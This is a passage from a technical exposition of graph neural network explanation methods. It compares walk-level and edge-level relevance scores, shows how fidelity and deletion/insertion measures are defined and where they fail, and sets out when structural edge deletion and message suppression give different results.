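The readout must also scale with its input, as a sum does, and the output must be a logit and not a probability.

The identity follows from the rule that IG divides a walk's contribution equally among the gates it crosses, as long as no ReLU switches. Under these conditions no ReLU does, and every walk crosses exactly L gates. Each crossing of an arc e therefore adds $R_W/L$ to the arc's score, where $R_W$ is the gradient-based relevance (the version with γ = 0):

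$$\mathrm{IG}_e=\sum_W k_W(e)\,\frac{R_W}{L}=\bar S(e)$$

In such a network, IG contains no information that gradient-based walk relevance lacks, and one backward pass gives its exact scores.

### How the identity fails in practice

Trained networks usually have biases, and many implementations leave self-connections ungated. The table shows how much each can matter. In one variant, node a adds 1 through an ungated self-connection, and in the other it has a bias of −1.

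| Arc | Self-connection: IG | Self-connection: layer average | Bias: IG | Bias: layer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c→a | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| d→a | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| e→b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a→v | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| b→v | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a→a | no gate | 0.5 | none | none |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Output | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With the self-connection, the walk a→a→v contributes 1. IG assigns all of it to a→v, the only step with a gate, while the layer average assigns half to the self-connection. The gap grows with depth. In a three-layer network, if a walk uses one arc and two self-connections, IG assigns the walk's full relevance to the arc, provided no ReLU switches on or off, while the layer average assigns it only a third.

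The bias has a larger effect because the ReLU at node a now stays off until the gates reach 0.5, so a→v receives credit only over the second half of the path. IG ranks a→v below b→v and the layer average ranks it higher, although removing either arc lowers the output by 1.

Attention breaks the second condition because its coefficients depend on node vectors that change as the gates close. Layer normalization can also break the identity. It divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so halving all messages may barely change what the next layer receives. He, Rafiey and colleagues used layer normalization in all their graph classifiers, so the identity would not hold for those models.

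A positive γ breaks the identity even when all the conditions hold, because it changes how each neuron divides its relevance. With γ = 1 in the first layer of the original network, the layer averages for c→a and d→a are 1.2 and −0.2 instead of 1.5 and −0.5. The other three averages and the total of 3 do not change.

A positive γ makes the scores more stable when large contributions nearly cancel, but it also understates evidence against the prediction, so whether it improves the scores depends on how they will be used.

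### What the projection loses

Different sets of walks can produce the same edge scores. Suppose node a receives messages from c and d and sends messages to v and w, and the output adds the values of v and w. In one network, the only relevant walks are c→a→v and d→a→w. In another, they are c→a→w and d→a→v. Each walk has a relevance of 2. This can happen if c and d fill different entries of a's vector and ReLUs let only one entry through at v and only the other at w. In both networks, every arc has a layer average of 1 and a best-walk score of 2. But cutting both c→a and a→v stops one walk in the first network, which lowers the output by 2, and both walks in the second, which lowers it by 4.

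Xiong and colleagues (2022) found such joint effects when explaining a prediction that a molecule causes mutations. The strongest evidence was an NO₂ group attached to a ring of carbon atoms. Walk scores showed that carbon and nitrogen contributed strongly in combination, as did nitrogen and oxygen. Scores for single atoms could not show this. Edge scores do better than atom scores because a bond joins two atoms, but each edge score covers only one bond, and the group and its ring span several.

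Schnake and colleagues used walks to study a known flaw of the image classifier VGG-16, which relies on the arm holding a dumbbell to recognize the dumbbell. The walks for the arm and the dumbbell stayed separate in two blocks of layers, then converged near the wrist in the last block. A map of important pixels would mark the arm and the dumbbell without showing that the network had combined them.

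Projection can also discard the order of steps. Information can cross the arc u→w in the first layer and then stay at w, or stay at u and cross in the second layer. The layer average is the same in both cases, though the separate layer scores would differ. Adding the scores of the two arcs of an undirected edge also discards the direction.

Projecting onto edges also discards the length of each walk. Schnake and colleagues examined a sarcastic sentence that a network had wrongly judged positive, and found that the relevant walks were too short to connect the words that together made it sarcastic. Edge scores would show that a pair such as "more entertained" counted as positive, but not that information had failed to travel further.

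### Cancellation

When positive and negative walks share an arc, the layer score and the layer average add them together. An arc can then score zero and still be essential, as in the following network:

1. Each node has three values. The first layer simply adds up the incoming vectors. Node a receives (3, 0, 0) from c and (0, 3, 0) from d, so its vector is (3, 3, 0). Node b receives (0, 0, 1) from e.
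2. Node v adds the vectors of a and b, which gives (3, 3, 1).
3. The output is ReLU(first value) − ReLU(second value − third value), which is 3 − 2 = 1.

The walks c→a→v, d→a→v and e→b→v have gradient-based relevances of 3, −3 and 1. The arc a→v therefore has a layer average of 0, and since the network meets the three conditions, its IG score is also 0. But removing a→v eliminates the entire output, because node v then receives only (0, 0, 1) and the output becomes 0 − ReLU(−1) = 0.

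The zero is misleading because of the ReLU. In a linear network, the edge gradient in one layer equals occlusion in that layer, so a layer score of zero means that removing the arc in that layer changes nothing. In this example, the second ReLU's output cannot go below zero, so the arc's negative effect is smaller than its score suggests.

The best-walk score of a→v is 3, which marks the arc as important but leaves out the walk that opposes the prediction. A maximum also does not account for how many walks pass through an arc. If ten walks with a relevance of 1 pass through one arc and a single walk with a relevance of 2 passes through another, the second arc ranks higher, even though the first has five times the total relevance.

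Such conflicts occur in trained networks. Xiong and colleagues (2023) list the 100 strongest walks through single neurons for one graph that contains a planted house pattern, and 64 of them are negative. One walk, with a relevance of −0.063, crosses an arc of the house in the first layer, and another, with a relevance of +0.037, crosses the same arc in the second. Schnake and colleagues observed that when the molecular network SchNet predicted a molecule's dipole moment, walks across three edges seemed to dampen the contributions of walks across one edge. Combining these walks into one score per bond would show only their net contribution.

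### The comparison of 2023

Xiong and colleagues (2023) tested edge scores on BA-2motif, a set of 1,000 synthetic graphs with 25 nodes each. Every graph consists of a random part and an attached pattern, either a house or a five-node cycle, and the network has to tell which pattern is present. They trained a three-layer GIN that classified every test graph correctly. They ranked the edges by each method's scores and, at each point in the ranking, measured recall, the share of the pattern's edges found so far.

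The edge-scoring methods compared were IG over edges, GNNExplainer, a simple gradient score, the input-layer version of GNN-LRP, and best-walk scores from AMP-ave. The best-walk scores reached 100% recall before any of the others.

The strongest walks in one graph with a cycle help to explain this result. The top 54 walks through single neurons have almost the same relevance, about 0.130, and together they cross all five edges of the cycle and no edge outside it. The next walks lie elsewhere and have a relevance of 0.101. A maximum over these walks gives every edge of the cycle the same high score. An average can rank some of the five edges lower because fewer walks cross them or because some of the walks that do have negative relevance.

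The test does not show that taking a maximum is better than averaging, because it did not include the layer average of GNN-LRP. The best-walk scores differ from IG in both the positive γ and the maximum, and from the input-layer version in both the maximum and the choice of layers. Recall of the planted pattern is also an imperfect standard. In the graph with the house, all 36 positive walks on the list have a relevance of 0.037, and some of them run entirely outside the house. The network may therefore use evidence outside the planted pattern, which this test counts as an error.

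In a second test, Xiong and colleagues (2023) looked for whole chains of infection in simulated epidemics. Each epidemic started with 2% of people infected and a 60% chance of infection per contact in each step. Their GCN predicted who would be infected almost as accurately as an ideal predictor could (82.51% against 83.1%). The five strongest walks included the true chain in 94.22% of cases, which was close to the recall of an ideal detector that knew the rules of the simulation.

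No other fast method produced walks, so AMP-ave was compared with chains built from edge IG, which had performed best in an earlier infection test. The 25 edges with the highest IG scores were joined into every possible chain of permitted length, and each chain was scored by the sum or the product of its edge scores. Both versions did clearly worse than AMP-ave. In one example with three possible chains, AMP-ave returned exactly those three, while the ten edges with the highest IG scores did not trace them.

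Part of this gap comes from how the chains were built. If one link in the true chain ranks 26th, that chain cannot appear. Adding positive scores favours long chains, while multiplying scores below 1 favours short ones. A better procedure might narrow the gap, but it could not always close it, because different sets of walks can have identical edge scores. Walks are the better unit for questions about routes, such as how an infection passed from person to person.

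### Why edge scores remain useful

Many questions are about edges, and projected scores are easier to use for these than walk scores. Projection gives each edge one score regardless of the network's depth, so a reader can inspect the whole list or draw the scores on the graph, whereas the number of walks multiplies with every layer.

Edge scores also allow comparisons between graphs, because two molecules have no walks in common but may both have double bonds. For example, Schnake and colleagues computed average bond relevances for SchNet.

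The projection can lose little when most of the relevance belongs to walks that stay at one atom or cross a single edge, since these walks carry no joint effect of several edges. This was the case in SchNet's energy prediction for paracetamol. The share of a single-edge walk's relevance that the edge receives still depends on the projection rule. SchNet has three interaction blocks here, so averaging over layers assigns two thirds of that relevance to the atoms' self-connections.

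An edge score is also easy to check by occlusion. There is no equally direct test for a walk, because blocking one of its messages in a single layer also stops every other walk that uses that message. Schnake and colleagues instead tested GNN-LRP by adding and removing whole nodes.

Edge scores can also suggest where to search for the strongest walks. A node is a good candidate when the arcs into it have large scores of opposite sign and the arc out of it has a score near zero. Node a in the cancellation example fits this pattern, since c→a and d→a have layer averages of 1.5 and −1.5, while a→v has 0.

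## How the fidelity of edge scores is measured

A trained network doesn't record which edges it relied on, so edge scores can't be checked against a known answer. A common alternative is to remove edges and run the network again. If the scores are good, the output should fall when the top-scored edges are removed and stay about the same when only those edges are kept. Researchers call this property fidelity, or faithfulness.

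### Necessity and sufficiency as formulas

Let S be the edges that an explanation selects, such as the top 10% by score, and let G∖S be the graph without them. The two basic measures are

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+=f(G)-f(G\setminus S),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^-=f(G)-f(S)$$

A high Fid⁺ means S is necessary for the prediction, and a Fid⁻ near zero means S is sufficient. Researchers average both scores over many graphs. Large sets tend to do well on both, so for a fair comparison, methods should be compared at the same sparsity, which is the share of edges that S leaves out.

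Some papers combine the two measures into one. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) lists the difference Fid⁺ − Fid⁻ among the standard measures. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of Fid⁺ and 1 − Fid⁻, which is low if either term is low.

Fid⁺ depends on the choice of f, which the formulas don't specify. In the small network, let S contain c→a and a→v. Removing both edges lowers the output from 3 to 1, so Fid⁺ is 2 if f is the output itself. If f is the probability of "yes", obtained by applying a sigmoid to the output, it falls from 0.95 to 0.73 and Fid⁺ is 0.22. If f is only the predicted answer, Fid⁺ is 0, because an output of 1 still means "yes". *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes two measures based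 on whether the answer changes. The probability of sufficiency is the percentage of graphs whose prediction stays the same when only S remains, and the probability of necessity is the percentage whose prediction changes when S is removed.

Papers also differ on whether Fid⁻ keeps its sign. The best GNNExplainer mask without penalties keeps every arc except d→a and raises the output to 4, so its Fid⁻ is −1. Under a signed formula, like the one in Zheng and colleagues' paper, this counts as better than a perfect score of 0. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) takes absolute values, so the same result becomes an error of 1. Signed errors can also cancel when averaged over graphs.

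A fidelity value means little without its formula, because papers differ in how they define "Fidelity+" and "Fidelity-" and in which class's output they measure. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), "Fidelity+" stands for adding the top-scored parts of the input and "Fidelity-" for removing them. Amara and colleagues measure the output for the true class, whereas Di Mauro and colleagues use the class that the network originally predicted, which is different whenever the network was wrong.

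### Deletion and insertion curves

A single set S also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. A deletion curve avoids this by recording the output as edges are removed one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. An insertion curve records the output as edges are added in the same order, starting from none. Borile, Perotti and Panisson (2023), in *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted both curves from image classification, along with an area score for predicted links.

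The area under a curve turns it into one number. A good ranking has a small area under its deletion curve and a large one under its insertion curve. Di Mauro and colleagues measure the area between the original output and the deletion curve instead, so a faster fall gives a larger area. They caution that a large area shows only that the output is sensitive to the removals, not that the explanation is better. If $U_q$ is the top-ranked fraction q of the arcs, their measure is

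$$F=\int_0^{0.5}\big[f(G)-f(G\setminus U_q)\big]\,dq$$

They stop at half of the arcs, and they approximate the integral from the outputs at q = 0, 0.1, …, 0.5.

In the small network, Integrated Gradients (IG) ranks the edges in the order c→a, a→v, e→b, b→v, d→a. The table compares this order with one that begins with the two edges into v, and with the average over all orders. The areas are calculated by joining the points with straight lines, with the share of edges running from 0 to 1. Deleting an edge from the graph and silencing its message give the same outputs in this network.

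| Order | Outputs during deletion | Area | Outputs during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 4, 3 | 2.3 |
| a→v, b→v, c→a, e→b, d→a | 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 4, 3 | 1.7 |
| Average of all orders | 3, 2, 1.1, 0.4, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0, 0, 0.4, 1.1, 2, 3 | 1.0 |

IG does worse on deletion because its two top arcs, c→a and a→v, lie on the same route. Once c→a is gone, removing a→v has no useful effect. IG's scores are sound shares of the output, but the output falls fastest when each route is cut once, and ranking arcs by their shares does not ensure this.

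The result is reversed on insertion. A route contributes nothing until all its edges are present, so completing the strongest route first, as the IG order does, builds up the output fastest. No order of these five edges is best for both tests, because the best deletion order must start with one edge from each route, while the best insertion order must start with two edges from the same route.

The bottom row is the control. Any order eventually destroys the output, so an area of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing that a random order averages 1.0. *Measuring What Matters* includes this control in a measure called pertinence, which is the share of points on the deletion curve at which the explanation's order has lowered the output more than a random order has, averaged over many random orders. The curve stops when the prediction changes, or after 100 removals. In the small network, the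 prediction changes after three removals in the IG order and two in the other.

Tied scores also need care. The GNNExplainer mask without penalties gives four arcs the same score of 1, so the deletion area depends on the order in which a program lists them. It can be anything from 0.5 to 1.1, which is worse than random. Averaged over all ways of breaking the ties, it is 0.7, the same as for IG.

### Fidelity and plausibility

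Plausibility is how well the edge scores agree with an answer that people consider correct, such as a house pattern that researchers planted or a chemical group known to be toxic. The usual measures are recall, F1 and the area under the ROC curve. Computing them doesn't involve running the network, so they can't show which edges the network uses.

Suppose a network has learned to recognize toxic molecules by a harmless bond that happens to be common among them. A correct explanation highlights that bond and gets a plausibility of zero, even though this is the case in which a chemist most needs the explanation.

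The opposite failure is also possible. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, studied self-explainable GNNs, in which one part of the network selects a subgraph and another part uses it to make the prediction. They trained such networks to select subgraphs very close to the ones people expected while also relying on attributes that those subgraphs did not contain.

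### Graphs unlike the training data

Removing edges can produce graphs unlike those the network was trained on. Its output may change because the graph is unusual, not because the edges mattered. Zheng and colleagues give the example of MUTAG, a set of molecules that may cause mutations. The accepted explanation for many of them is an NO₂ group, which has two edges. Testing whether this group is sufficient requires running the network on a "molecule" with only two bonds.

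Amara and colleagues found signs of the problem by scoring three artificial explainers. Truth gives high scores to the planted edges, Inverse gives them low scores, and Random assigns scores by chance. Of all the methods they compared, Inverse had the best fidelity on one dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, and Random had the best on the synthetic BA-2Motifs graphs. Plain fidelity can't be used to tell whether the networks ignored the planted patterns or fidelity was measuring something other than the edges' importance to the network.

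Their remedy, GInX-Eval, adapts the network to the damaged graphs:

1. Score the edges of every training and test graph with the method under test.
2. Remove the top 10% from each graph.
3. Fine-tune the trained network on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
5. Repeat for 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%.

If accuracy still falls after fine-tuning, the removed edges contained information that the network could not recover from the rest. The artificial explainers gave the expected results on graphs with planted houses and grids. With fine-tuning, accuracy dropped sharply after 10% of the edges were removed according to Truth, but did not drop when edges were removed according to Inverse. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell with all three explainers.

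The procedure requires up to nine rounds of fine-tuning for every method, and Amara and colleagues recommend it only for occasional validation. Fine-tuning also changes what is measured, because a network that relied on one of two redundant patterns can learn to use the other, and the edges it originally relied on then look unimportant. Amara and colleagues note that accuracy may stay flat until all the correlated edges are gone. On MUTAG, it was still 85% after they removed half of the edges at random. On every dataset except one, Random also lowered accuracy about as much as Truth did, which makes it hard to tell good methods from bad ones.

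Retraining has another weakness, because the pattern of removals can itself reveal the class. If an explainer always removes a ring from toxic molecules and a chain from harmless ones, the retrained network can learn to predict toxicity from what is missing. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in an earlier retraining method for images.

Robust fidelity, from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper, leaves the network unchanged and removes fewer edges than ordinary fidelity, so the altered graphs stay closer to the originals. To measure necessity, it removes a fraction α of the explanation's edges at random, repeats this many times and averages the results. To measure sufficiency, it does the same to the edges outside the explanation. At α = 1, the measure is the same as ordinary fidelity.

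Partial removal requires only more forward passes, but it favours sets in which every edge matters on its own, so it can rank explanations differently from full removal even where the network is perfectly reliable. In the small network, removing all of the explanation {c→a, a→v} lowers the output by 2, and removing all of {a→v, b→v} lowers it by 3. With α = 1/2, one edge is removed at a time, and the order flips because the average drop is 2 for the first explanation and 1.5 for the second.

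F-Fidelity combines the two ideas. It fine-tunes the network once, on inputs with up to a fraction β of their elements removed at random. Because no explainer guides these removals, they can't leak the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every explainer. The test then removes random parts of the explanation, as in robust fidelity, but never more than a fraction β of the whole input. In a graph with 25 edges and β = 0.1, for example, the test could remove at most two edges of a five-edge explanation.

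Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by degrading good explainers by known amounts, so that the correct ranking was known in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures on images, time series and text. It still needs training data and one round of fine-tuning, and it tests the explanation on the fine-tuned network rather than the original. If fine-tuning changes which edges matter, a correct explanation of the original network can score below an incorrect one.

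### When the network does not use the planted answer

Edge scores can also be checked against a pattern that researchers have planted in the data. The researchers then know what determines the label, but not how the network finds it. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made this criticism in 2021. According to Agarwal and colleagues, they argued that an arbitrary pattern in the data may not match what the GNN has learned, and they built new benchmark datasets to reduce the mismatch.

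A correct explanation can differ from a benchmark's ground truth. A house consists of a square and a triangle, so a network can distinguish houses from five-node cycles by detecting the triangle alone, provided that the rest of the graph contains no triangles. An explanation that marks only the triangle would then be correct but miss half of the house. With two classes, the network can also detect houses and predict "cycle" whenever it finds none. No edge of the cycle then supports the prediction, although the ground truth includes all five. A poorly trained network may use neither pattern.

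One reply is to check the planted answer before using it, and Amara and colleagues propose GInX-Eval for this. The sharp drop for Truth on the house-and-grid graphs is reasonable evidence that the patterns in those graphs contain information the network needs, but it does not show that the original network uses every edge in the patterns. A network with weights set by hand gives a firmer standard because one can work out what each edge does, but such networks are small and provide little evidence about explanations of large ones.

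### Measures that disagree and explanations that say nothing

Fidelity measures differ in which changes to the graph they allow, and this difference alone can decide the result. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, proved that for some networks and graphs, choosing different changes can move an explanation's score across the whole possible range. They also compared two self-explainable networks, LECI and GSAT, on synthetic graphs. LECI scored 81 on sufficiency and GSAT 78 when the test could replace the graph outside the explanation with part of another graph. When the test could only remove random edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. These differences are small, but papers often rank methods by similar ones.

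Common measures of necessity also don't penalize an explanation for including irrelevant edges. In a one-layer GNN on a long line of nodes that send messages towards the last one, only the final edge can affect the last node's prediction. An explanation with that edge alone has the same Fid⁺ as one with the whole line, because removing either cuts the last node off from its neighbour. Robust fidelity has the same problem, since the chance of removing the relevant edge doesn't depend on how many irrelevant edges the explanation includes.

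Azzolin and colleagues (2025) therefore remove the same number of edges from every explanation, set in proportion to the dataset's average graph size. If the test removes one edge, it always removes the relevant edge from a one-edge explanation, but does so only one time in ten if the explanation also contains nine irrelevant edges. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% to the top 90% of the graph, robust fidelity rose from 18 to 21, while their measure fell from 54 to 34.

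Perfect fidelity is not a sensible goal either. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) consider injective GNNs, which never give two different neighbourhoods the same vector. An explanation is perfectly faithful if changes outside it never affect the output and changes inside it always do. For these networks, only the whole computation graph meets both conditions, so the explanation would be the same whatever the network had learned. Useful explanations have to give up some fidelity to be small.

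Small explanations can be uninformative too, as the 2026 paper shows with graphs of red and blue nodes. The task is to predict which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which don't affect the answer. The first part of a self-explainable GNN can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node to signal "red" or the violet node to signal "blue". The second part makes its prediction from that signal. The prediction is always correct, but the explanation is a single irrelevant node.

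Azzolin and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained three kinds of network to behave like this and counted how many of the explanations each measure rejected. They allowed each measure up to 50 attempts per explanation. The table gives the range across the three kinds.

| Test | Coloured nodes | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (Fid⁻) | 12–32% | 21–70% |
| Remove the explanation (Fid⁺) | 15–27% | 4–5% |
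| Remove random edges outside it | 0–11% | 70–75% |
| Swap the rest of the graph | 0–3% | 99% |
| EST | 48–49% | 94–97% |

The extension sufficiency test (EST), proposed in the same paper, runs the network on many graphs that each combine the explanation with some part of the rest of the original graph. It rejects the explanation if any of these graphs changes the prediction. EST was the only test that worked reasonably well on both datasets. But because it looks for the worst case, one unusual graph can make it reject a good explanation. It also can't detect when an explanation includes unnecessary edges. On a dataset of sentences, GSAT returned whole graphs as explanations, and EST rejected none of them.

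The problem also arises without an attack. After ordinary training on the coloured nodes, with settings that favoured small explanations, EST rejected between 59% and 87% of the explanations.

These rejection rates don't apply to IG, GNNExplainer or GNN-LRP, because those methods explain a fixed network, which cannot learn to send signals through its explanation. The measures still have the same blind spots when used on these methods. For example, a high Fid⁺ doesn't rule out padding.

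### Matching the measure to the scores

Signed shares, such as IG scores, can first be checked for completeness, which needs no ranking. Edges should then be deleted in order of their signed scores, and the change in output should be recorded with its sign. The test can also start with the most negative edges, whose removal should raise the output, as removing d→a raises it from 3 to 4. Absolute values would hide whether the output rose or fell, so this success would look the same as a failure.

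The curves depend only on the order of the scores, not their sizes. To test the sizes, one can compare the total score of a group of edges with the drop when they are removed. For {c→a, a→v}, the IG scores add up to 2.5 and the drop is 2, while for {a→v, b→v}, they add up to 1.5 and the drop is 3. These gaps reflect interactions between edges, so they measure how far one number per edge can be trusted and are not necessarily mistakes.

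A GNNExplainer mask describes a set of edges, so measures on sets suit it better than curves. Necessity is a more independent test than sufficiency, the natural choice, because the mask was trained for nearly what sufficiency measures. A good sufficiency result therefore mostly confirms that the training worked. With a size penalty, the best mask for the small network keeps only c→a and a→v. The answer is still "yes" when these edges are removed, which shows that the mask left out a second route. Necessity should use a fixed number of removals so that padding counts against the mask, and results should be averaged over several restarts and random tie-breaks.

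For projected walk relevance, the right measure depends on the projection. The layer average is a signed share and can be tested in the same way as IG. A best-walk score marks whole routes, so the insertion curve is fairer. Scores from a single layer need the most caution. In the small network, the first-layer projection ranks c→a first and e→b second, and removing those two edges brings the output to 0. Its deletion area is 0.5, the best possible, because every route crosses the first layer exactly once, so removing that layer's edges cuts every route. On deletion alone, this projection would beat IG even though it assigns no relevance to a→v or b→v.

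## Two meanings of removing an edge

Fidelity tests remove edges and rerun the network, but many GNNs allow two ways to remove an edge, and these can move the output in opposite directions. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph, such as degrees, normalization and attention. Message suppression sets the edge's message to zero but still counts the edge when computing the coefficients of the other messages. Neither removes nodes or changes their features.

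Suppose node v averages the messages from three neighbours, p, q and r, which send 1, 2 and 6. Each message has a coefficient of 1/3, so v receives 3. If p→v and q→v are removed by structural deletion, r is v's only neighbour, so the coefficient of r's message rises to 1 and v receives 6. Under message suppression, the coefficient stays at 1/3 and v receives 2.

### When the two removals coincide

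Di Mauro and colleagues prove that both removals give the same output, for every graph and every set of removed arcs, if each layer meets two conditions:

- Adding a zero message never changes the result of the aggregation. This is true of a sum but not of an average, because the zero still counts in the denominator.
- For given node vectors, the coefficient of a message does not depend on which other arcs exist.

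The readout must also use only the final node vectors. The proof goes layer by layer. Both versions of the network start from the same features. If the node vectors entering a layer are the same in both versions, the surviving messages and their coefficients are the same too, and the extra zeros under suppression change nothing, so the vectors leaving the layer are also the same.

A GIN meets both conditions because it sums its messages and gives every neighbour a coefficient of 1. The small network from the earlier sections does too.

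A GCN also sums messages, but its coefficients depend on the nodes' degrees. If the sender of a message has one neighbour and the receiver has three, deleting the receiver's edges to its other two neighbours raises the message's coefficient from 0.35 to 0.5, and the receiver's coefficient for itself from 1/4 to 1/2. The messages the receiver sends also get larger coefficients, because those depend on its degree too.

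In an attention layer, the softmax makes the coefficients depend on one another. If three messages have coefficients of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the strongest raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4, while suppressing it leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2. (In later layers, attention coefficients can change under suppression too, because the node vectors have changed, but the softmax still counts the silenced arcs.)

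The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a layer multiplies each message by the number of neighbours and then takes the average. This layer violates both conditions, but the violations cancel and the result is an ordinary sum.

When a layer sums its messages, the gap between the two removals at a node in the first layer has a simple formula:

$$\Delta_v=\sum_{\text{surviving }u\to v}\big(c_{uv}^{\text{after}}-c_{uv}^{\text{before}}\big)\,m_{uv}$$

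Here $m_{uv}$ is the message before it is multiplied by its coefficient. The average at v is a sum with coefficients of 1/3, so the gap is (1 − 1/3) × 6 = 4, the difference between 6 and 2. Only the arcs that stay contribute to the gap. Large changes in the coefficients don't always produce a large gap, because the messages on those arcs can cancel out.

Di Mauro and colleagues checked the conditions on untrained networks by trying every possible set of removals in a small graph. The largest difference between the logits was zero for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2, a revised attention layer. They also tested GraphSAGE, a layer that can sum or average its messages. With the same weights, the largest difference was zero for the sum and 0.410 for the average.

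### Gates before and after normalization

Integrated Gradients (IG) and GNNExplainer also use gates to remove edges gradually while they compute their scores. A structural gate acts before the network computes degrees or attention, so closing it amounts to structural deletion. Closing a message gate amounts to message suppression, because the gate multiplies the finished message.

To compare structural and message gates, suppose v includes itself in its average with a message of zero. The output is then (0 + 1 + 2 + 6)/4 = 2.25. With all gates set to t, the output is 9t/(1 + 3t) for structural gates and 9t/4 for message gates.

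| Arc | Message | IG, structural gates | IG, message gates | Output drop, structural deletion | Output drop, message suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p→v | 1 | −0.17 | 0.25 | −0.42 | 0.25 |
| q→v | 2 | 0.29 | 0.5 | −0.08 | 0.5 |
| r→v | 6 | 2.14 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Total | | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

Both sets of IG scores add up to 2.25, so a completeness check can't show which gate a program used. However, the two sets give p→v opposite signs. Its score is positive with a message gate, which affects only the arc's own message, and that message is positive. With a structural gate, the score is negative because the arc also dilutes the larger message from r, and this dilution outweighs the arc's own message.

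The choice of gate can also change the ranking. Suppose the output adds the value of another node, which averages its own value of 0 with a message of 0.8 from its only neighbour. The arc from that neighbour scores 0.4 with either gate, so it ranks above q→v with structural gates and below it with message gates.

GNN-LRP treats the coefficients as fixed numbers, so its projected edge scores correspond to message gates. For a GCN, IG can equal the layer average only if the gates come after the normalization.

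Researchers disagreed early on about what a mask should affect. Li and Saúde (2020), in *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, argued that if a network uses edge weights to filter messages, a mask should affect both the filtering and the normalization. Schlichtkrull and colleagues took nearly the opposite view that year, pointing out that many edges may matter only for normalization, so GraphMask replaces messages but keeps the edges.

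*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) uses a structural mask. It looks for the fewest edges whose deletion changes a node's predicted class, and it recomputes the degrees after every change to the mask. This suits the aim of finding out how the prediction would differ if the edges did not exist.

PyTorch Geometric contains both kinds of removal. In its source code, the GCN layer computes degrees from the edge weights before normalizing, so gates passed as edge weights are structural. The library's explanation masks instead multiply each finished message in the message-passing code, and self-connections added by the layer keep a mask value of 1. The library's fidelity function uses these masks, so it measures message suppression. The suppression is also partial unless the user first rounds the mask to zeros and ones. For example, when the function "removes" an arc with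 a mask value of 0.7, 30% of the message remains.

To delete an edge structurally, a user can run the network on a reduced graph. PyTorch Geometric's documentation describes how to extract one. The deletion fails without warning if the GCN layer's caching option is on, because the layer then reuses the original edges and coefficients.

### An average without a self-connection

Structural gates can make IG break down completely. Return to the original node v, which averages 1, 2 and 6 without including itself. With structural gates, its output is

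$$f=\frac{g_p+2g_q+6g_r}{g_p+g_q+g_r}$$

If all the gates equal t, t cancels and the output is 3 for every t above zero. But the derivatives with respect to the three gates are −2/(3t), −1/(3t) and 1/t. The integral of 1/t from 0 to 1 is infinite, so none of the three edges has a finite Integrated Gradients score.

A program would still return numbers. With the step-by-step sum described earlier, the score for r→v is 5.19 after 100 steps and 9.34 after 6,400, and it keeps growing with more steps. The three scores always add up to zero, but the output rises from 0 to 3 if an empty average counts as zero, so the completeness error stays at 100% however many steps one uses. One can therefore detect the problem with the usual check.

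Completeness fails here because the output jumps as soon as the gates open. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) proves completeness for functions that are differentiable at almost every point on the path and Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. No fixed multiple works near zero in this example, since a tiny change in the gates can move the output from 0 to 3.

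Starting the path slightly above zero gives finite scores, but they still add up to zero and their sizes depend on the starting point. Message gates do work, and give the three arcs scores of 1/3, 2/3 and 2, which add up to 3. For questions about structural deletion, deleting each arc on its own also works. Deleting the first raises the output by 1, deleting the second raises it by 0.5, and deleting the third lowers it by 1.5.

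An ungated self-connection also prevents the breakdown, because the denominator never reaches zero. PyTorch Geometric's GCN layer adds one by default. If the gates multiply the exponentiated values, attention without self-connections has the same problem as the average, because a common factor cancels in the softmax.

### Testing each ranking under both removals

Di Mauro and colleagues tested how much the choice matters in trained networks. They used nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real, with GIN, GCN and GATv2 networks of two to five layers. They tested 22 of the 27 possible combinations of dataset and architecture. For each combination, they trained ten networks at each depth from different random seeds and explained predictions for up to 50 test graphs per network.

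For every graph, they computed one IG ranking with structural gates and another with message gates. They then measured each ranking's deletion area under both kinds of removal. The area is larger when the output falls further.

The nine GIN combinations served as controls, since the two removals should agree exactly for them. The largest difference on the logit was about 10⁻⁵, consistent with rounding error. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded the GCN and GATv2 networks for the toxicity dataset Tox21 because these networks predicted the same class for nearly every molecule, which left 11 combinations.

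Each entry in the table is the deletion area of the matching ranking, which is the one built with the same removal as the test, minus that of the other ranking. A positive number means the matching ranking did better. The last two columns repeat the comparison with GNNExplainer masks.

| Dataset and network | IG, structural test | IG, suppression test | GNNExplainer, structural test | GNNExplainer, suppression test |
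|---|---|---|---|---|
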